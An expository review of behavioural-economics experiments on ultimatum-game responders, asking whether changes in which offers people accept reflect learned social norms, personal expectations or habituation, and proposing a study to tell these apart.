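In norm-training experiments, responders have to work out from the offers that proposers have become more or less generous. Xiang and colleagues first accustomed groups to either high or low offers and then changed the average. This design tests whether people treat the same medium offer differently depending on the offers they saw earlier. According to Morasse and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind found that a run of low offers changed how often adults rejected medium ones.

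In the study of patients with brain damage, those with insula damage adapted abnormally slowly but were more sensitive than healthy people to offers below the norm.

Morasse and colleagues tried the same approach with 30 children. The children thought the offers came from others their age, but a computer generated them. Medium offers averaged 8 tokens out of 20, and low offers averaged 4. After the run of low offers, the children's rejection rate for medium offers was 7.75 percentage points lower than before, or about 1.6 fewer rejections for every 20 medium offers.

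No comparison group received medium offers throughout, so the children may have changed for other reasons. They might have learned that accepting earns more tokens, or grown tired of rejecting.

Norm learning would predict some change even without low offers. In the model that fitted best, children start by expecting 10 tokens and adjust as they play. At the average learning speed, a child would expect about 8.6 tokens on average during the first 20 offers and 6.8 during the last 20. If all 60 offers had been medium, the average for the last 20 would still have fallen to about 8.0. About a third of the fall from 8.6 to 6.8 would therefore have happened without low offers.

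The children's feelings are another problem for norm learning. If they accepted more medium offers because they had come to expect less, those offers should have pleased them more than before. But the children rated their feelings about the medium offers at 7.3 out of 9 before the low offers and 7.1 after, a difference well within chance. Morasse and colleagues suggest that children may not report such feelings accurately. It's also possible that the children had learned to take the tokens while disliking the offers as much as before.

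### Learning what someone else would reject

A responder might also change her standards after learning what other responders reject. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) tested this in two online experiments with 200 Americans each, reported in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*.

Participants first responded to offers on their own behalf. They then made decisions for another responder, called the Teacher, and after each decision they saw whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. For half the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only offers below half the pie. For the others, the Teacher also tended to reject offers well above half, which few people do. Finally, participants responded on their own behalf again. The proposers were fictitious, and the experimenters had set the Teacher's preferences in advance.

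Participants tended to adopt the Teacher's preferences. Those whose Teacher disliked very generous offers increased their own rejections more than the other group did, by an extra 10 percentage points for offers of about 70% of the pie and an extra 15 points for offers of about 90%. They also came to rate these offers as less fair.

In the second experiment, participants didn't find out what the Teacher thought of the most extreme offers, around 10% and 90% of the pie. Those whose Teacher rejected offers of 70% still increased their own rejections of 90% offers by 12 points more than the others did. They had apparently worked out that the Teacher disliked unequal splits, rather than just memorizing the response to each offer.

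Neither earnings nor expected offers can easily explain these differences. Participants' decisions for the Teacher didn't affect their own pay, and both groups saw the same kinds of offers. But participants may have been trying to please the experimenter, since they had just spent a long time receiving feedback on which choice was preferred.

The evidence about low offers is weaker. Both Teachers disliked low offers, and participants in both groups rejected more of them after the learning phase, as norm learning would predict. But Zhang and colleagues had no group with an indifferent Teacher, so some of the increase could have come from practice. They point to their earlier research with an indifferent Teacher, in which rejection rates changed little.

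Such learning also probably played little part in the pooled experiments, because responders in an ordinary session don't see what other responders accept and can only guess it from the offers they get.

### Smaller changes in ordinary sessions

Most of these experiments involve much larger changes than responders see in an ordinary session. In Herz and Taubinsky's first experiment, responders had seen offers averaging 14% or 57% of the money. Morasse and colleagues cut the average offer in half. In the pooled data, the average offer stayed at about 42% throughout.

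In an ordinary session, some responders happen to get higher offers than others. Suppose that after several rounds one responder has seen and accepted offers averaging 37% of the pie, and another has seen and accepted offers averaging 47%. Herz and Taubinsky's estimates for the first round imply that the offer the second responder considers fair would be about 4.6 percentage points higher than the first responder's, and the lowest offer she would accept about 2.3 points higher.

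If thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier example, an experimenter who measured each threshold once would need more than 400 responders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Herz and Taubinsky's first experiment had 75 responders altogether. Most experiments are too small to show whether ordinary variation in offers changes what people accept, and it is risky to assume that the effects of large changes scale down in proportion.

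There is also little evidence on whether pessimists become stricter, as they must if norm learning is to explain the fall in acceptance of low offers. Herz and Taubinsky's responders from the stingy market are the closest case with real proposers. They received better offers in the ultimatum game than before, so their thresholds should have risen. But their average threshold over all 15 rounds was about 36 chips, the same as in the first round. The gap between the groups narrowed because responders from the generous market became more lenient.

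This isn't strong evidence against norm learning, because the offers didn't improve much. Herz and Taubinsky's regressions imply that these responders now received just under 50 chips on average, or a little under a quarter of the money. Given the weights in their model, this improvement would raise the average threshold over the 15 rounds by only about one chip.

Giorgetta and colleagues' data could provide a better test. The students expected too little from the supposedly stingy group, and their expectations rose by about €0.80 as they played. If norm learning is right, they should have rejected more offers of €2 towards the end of those 20 rounds than at the beginning. Experimenters could also ask responders what they expect before the first round of an ordinary session with real proposers, then check whether those who expected low offers become less willing to accept 20% of the pie as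 they play.

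## Is the thing learned a social norm or a personal expectation?

If pessimists become stricter as they play, it would still be unclear whether they had learned a social norm or only changed their expectations. The models of norm learning contain only an expected offer, and a responder can come to expect higher offers without learning anything about right and wrong.

### Three things that change together

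A social norm is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. The ultimatum game could have two such rules, one that proposers should offer about half and another that responders should reject anything much lower. A responder may reject a low offer to punish the proposer for breaking the first rule, even if she thinks nobody would blame her for accepting.

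Suppose she rejects an offer of 2 out of 10. She might know that proposers usually offer more, she might believe that most people disapprove of such offers, or she might simply be used to getting 4 or 5. These reasons predict different reactions to new information:

| What changes | If she rejects because 2 is unusual | If she rejects because others disapprove | If she rejects because she is used to more |
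|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that most other responders also get 2 | More willing to accept | No change | No change |
| She learns that most people think 2 is acceptable, though few offer it | No change | More willing to accept | No change |
| Her own recent offers were low, but she knows that others got 5 | No change | No change | More willing to accept |

In an ordinary session, a responder sees only the offers she gets, so they are her only evidence of what is common. People tend to assume that others approve of what most people do. A responder who expects 2 and then gets 5, 4 and 5 will get used to higher offers, conclude that they are common, and perhaps decide that a 2 would be an insult. She will probably reject the next 2 whichever of these matters to her, so we can't tell from a fall in acceptance what she learned.

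Herz and Taubinsky's responders demanded more after seeing high offers made to other people, so they weren't judging only by what they were used to getting. It is harder to tell whether responders care about what is common or about what others approve of.

### The same 8–2 split with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, had people play four simplified ultimatum games. In each, the proposer could offer an 8–2 split in his own favour. His alternative was a 5–5 split in one game, a 2–8 split that favoured the responder in another, and a 10–0 split that left her with nothing in a third. In the fourth game he had no alternative.

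According to Cooper and Kagel, responders rejected the 8–2 split 45% of the time when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and 18% of the time when he had no choice. They also rejected it significantly less often when the alternative was 2–8 or 10–0 than when it was 5–5.

A responder who judged offers only by what she was used to getting would treat the 8–2 split the same way in all four games. The same people played all four games and weren't told any results in between, so the offers they had received in the past can't explain why their responses to the split differed between games.

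But a responder could also be disappointed because she had predicted a better offer. Proposers chose 8–2 only 31% of the time when the alternative was 5–5, 73% when it was 2–8, and always when it was 10–0. A responder who predicted this correctly would expect 4.1 on average in the game with 5–5, 3.6 in the game with 2–8, and 2 in the other two. If she minds disappointment as much as the responder in earlier examples (*a* = 2), she rejects a 2 whenever she expects more than 3, so she would reject it in the games with 5–5 and 2–8 and accept it in the other two.

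Disappointment can explain much of the pattern if responders predict what proposers will do in each new game. It can't explain why 18% rejected the split when the proposer had no choice, because those responders knew they would be offered 2. Falk and colleagues conclude that preferences over the final division can't fully explain rejections either, since that division is the same in every game.

Cooper and Kagel suggest that some of the 18% who rejected the forced 8–2 split may not have understood that the proposer's choice was irrelevant. They contrast this result with an experiment by Charness and Rabin in which 36 people chose between an 800–200 split that favoured someone else and nothing for either player. All 36 accepted the split.

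### Offers that nobody chose

An experimenter can separate blame from disappointment by keeping the likely offers the same and changing who picks them. Blount (1995) came close to this in an experiment in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, where responders demanded less from a computer than from a human proposer. Everyone played only once, so nobody could get used to past offers in the game.

In the main version, people stated the smallest offer they would accept before learning whether they would be proposers or responders. In another version, they knew they would be responders and saw the distribution the offers would come from. They still demanded significantly less from the computer. If Blount showed everyone the same distribution, responders had the same information about likely offers in both cases, so disappointment can't explain the difference. A norm can explain it, because a computer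 that picks offers at random doesn't break a rule about how people should treat each other.

However, responders in this version were also much more lenient towards human proposers. The share willing to accept $1 or less rose from under 35% to over 60%. Blount thinks they became more self-interested because they knew their role and had the proposal in an envelope attached to their papers. Seeing the distribution could also have lowered their expectations. Both changes came together, so we can't separate their effects.

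Offers that fall short of responders' standard seem to make them angry, whatever that standard is. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Xiao and Houser in which some responders could send the proposer a written message. With this option, the rejection rate for offers of 20% or less fell from 60% to 32%, and responders answered about 80% of the low offers with a message expressing negative emotions. In an experiment by Grimm and Mengel, responders spent ten minutes on an unrelated questionnaire before deciding. Their rejection rate for offers of 20% to 30% was 20%, compared with 60% to 80% without the delay.

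An unrelated questionnaire is unlikely to change what people consider common or acceptable. Responders can therefore know that an offer breaks a norm and still accept it once they have calmed down.

### Ruling out the lowest offers

Halevy and Peters (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences: Outcomes, Intentions or Interdependence?*, varied the minimum offer in a game much closer to the ordinary ultimatum game. The pie was $55, and 112 students in Vancouver played two or three rounds. Proposers won their role by estimating the number of diamonds in a rectangle. Each made offers to several responders at once, and no pair met again. Two sessions had no minimum offer, one had a minimum of $2, and one had a minimum of $5.

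If responders care only about how the money is divided, the minimum shouldn't affect whether they accept a given offer. If they judge kindness by what else the proposer could have done, they should accept an offer of $10 as often as before or less often, because a proposer who can't offer less than $5 shows less kindness by offering $10. The $5 minimum had the opposite effect:

| | No minimum | $2 minimum | $5 minimum |
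|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of $8–12 | 19% | 13% | 43% |
| Acceptance of $13–17 | 49% | 72% | 79% |
| Acceptance of $18–22 | 74% | 68% | 87% |
| Average offer after the first round | $22.26 | $22.99 | $17.56 |

The change was clearest for offers of $13–17, about 24% to 31% of the pie. Halevy and Peters explain it by what an offer reveals about the proposer. In their model, responders dislike accepting offers from greedy people, and the greediest proposers make higher offers because they most want to avoid rejection. When there is a minimum, some of these proposers make the lowest permitted offer, and so do less greedy proposers who would otherwise have offered less. Because both groups make that offer, responders still sometimes reject it, but they accept it more often than before.

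Learning what offers are common also fits these results. Over all rounds, offers averaged roughly $22 without a minimum and $18 with the $5 minimum. A responder with an *a* of 2 accepts anything above two thirds of what she expects, so her threshold would be around $15 without the minimum and $12 with it. Actual acceptance rates passed 50% at roughly these amounts.

Responders don't seem to have judged each offer against the others they received, though. Halevy and Peters found that an offer's rank among those a responder received had no significant effect on acceptance once the offer's size was taken into account. This counts somewhat against the idea that responders learned a personal standard from recent offers, although a small sample could easily have hidden such an effect.

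A minimum might also suggest that the experimenter considers low offers acceptable. Halevy and Peters ran the session with a $2 minimum to test this, and conclude that the $2 minimum had no significant effect. But acceptance of $13–17 was nearly as high there as with the $5 minimum, and the difference from the sessions without a minimum is significant at the 10% level in their table. They ran only one session with each minimum, so an unusually lenient group could explain part of the result. However, their earlier pen-and-paper version gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

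### Whether people think rejecting is right

Capraro asked Americans recruited online what was morally right. Of the 177 people asked about proposers, 92% said offering half was right, and of the 176 asked about responders, 72% said demanding half was. Yet according to Cooper and Kagel, responders in an ordinary two-person game reject only about 20% of offers of around 40% of the pie, so many people who think demanding half is right presumably don't act on it.

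To test whether moral views affect decisions, he had 575 people play both roles with a pie of 10 cents. Between the two decisions, each person chose one of two ways to divide money among three people. The equal option gave everyone 13 cents. The other option had a larger total and gave 15 cents to the person choosing, 23 to a second person and 13 to a third. The instructions called the equal option "nice" for some participants and the larger option "nice" for others.

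Capraro assumed that selfish people would always choose the larger option, that people who dislike inequality would always choose the equal one, and that people who want to do the right thing would choose whichever option had the label. If this last group demands more than selfish people in the ultimatum game, people who choose the larger option should demand more on average when it has the label. They demanded 34% of the pie when it had the label and 35% when it didn't. Capraro concludes that morally motivated people demand about as little as selfish ones.

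The results for people who chose the equal option fit this conclusion less well. Their average demand was 41% when that option had the label and 38% when it didn't. If morally motivated people demand little, their presence in this group should have made the average lower with the label. The difference may be chance, since the label had no significant effect on how the two groups of choosers differed. The test also assumes that people who follow a label in one game would also act on their morals in another. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that moral views cause rejections, but it doesn't rule this out, and Capraro distinguishes between morality having no major role and having no role.

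Capraro describes two other studies that give morality a larger role. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people who followed rules more closely in an unrelated task also rejected low offers more often. These people didn't make higher offers, but that may be because even selfish proposers have a good reason to offer nearly half. The link between rule-following and rejection is only a correlation, and rule-followers may differ from other people in many ways.

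When Eriksson and colleagues called rejection "payoff reduction", people chose it less often and judged it to be more wrong. The change in wording doesn't affect the payoffs or the offers people are used to, so this is better evidence that approval of rejecting affects whether people reject. But the new name may also have made responders think more about the harm to the proposer.

### What people think others approve of

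A social norm depends on what people think others approve of, which can differ from their own moral views. Krupka and Weber developed a way to measure these beliefs. Participants read about a decision and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among the other participants. Someone who has no objection to rejecting an offer but thinks most people disapprove therefore has a financial reason to rate rejection as inappropriate.

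Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method mainly to compare people with AI models acting for them, but about 500 Americans rated an ultimatum game between two people. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer from a $10 pie, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), with "somewhat appropriate" at 0.33. The instructions also asked them to answer truthfully from their own opinions, so the ratings may mix private views with beliefs about others.

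| Offer | Average rating of rejecting it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 |
| $1 | 0.41 |
| $2 | 0.32 |
| $3 | 0.17 |
| $4 | −0.02 |
| $5 | −0.36 |

On average, people rated rejecting $2 as somewhat appropriate and rejecting an equal split as somewhat inappropriate. Even rejecting an offer of nothing, which costs the responder nothing, received an average appropriateness rating of only 0.48. The rule for dividing money seems much clearer than the rule for rejecting offers. In a separate experiment with British participants, giving half in a dictator game received an average rating of 0.78, and giving nothing received −0.75.

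Niszczota and Antoniou write in one place that the norm is for responders to reject unfair offers, and in another that earlier research found no clear norm for responders. Their participants' ratings suggest that rejecting a low offer is allowed, but not that it is required. Participants rated only rejecting, so we don't know whether they would disapprove of a responder who accepted $2. If they wouldn't, no norm requires her to reject it.

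The ratings could still produce thresholds like those in the pooled data. Suppose a responder values one point on the scale at $10 and thinks others are neutral about accepting. She would reject an offer of $2 because the approval she gains is worth $3.20 to her, more than the $2 she gives up. She would accept $3 because rejecting it would bring approval worth only $1.70. If responders start with different ideas about what others approve of and learn the average view, some could become stricter about offers of 20% and others more lenient about offers of 30%.

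Most of Capraro's participants stated an equal split as the moral standard, but learning that standard would not produce the pattern in the pooled data. Responders who learned to demand half would reject more offers of 30% and 40%, whereas acceptance of larger offers rose.

### The study that is missing

To find out whether responders learn a norm, researchers would have to measure shared norms before and after repeated play. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants rated the game without playing it, and Capraro's played each role once. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026) reviews 31 studies of what influences responders, and none of the studies in its tables did this. The review covers only a small part of the literature, so such a study may already exist.

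An experimenter could collect Krupka–Weber ratings from some participants before ten rounds with strangers and from others afterwards. Using separate groups would prevent the early ratings from affecting how the second group played. Both groups would also state what offers they expected, and a comparison group would spend the same time on an unrelated task.

If responders learn a norm, their ratings of rejecting low offers should become more alike with play, and more so than in the comparison group. If only the offers they expect become more alike, they have probably learned what is common or got used to the offers they received. The experimenter could separate these two explanations by showing some responders every offer in the session and others only the offers they receive.
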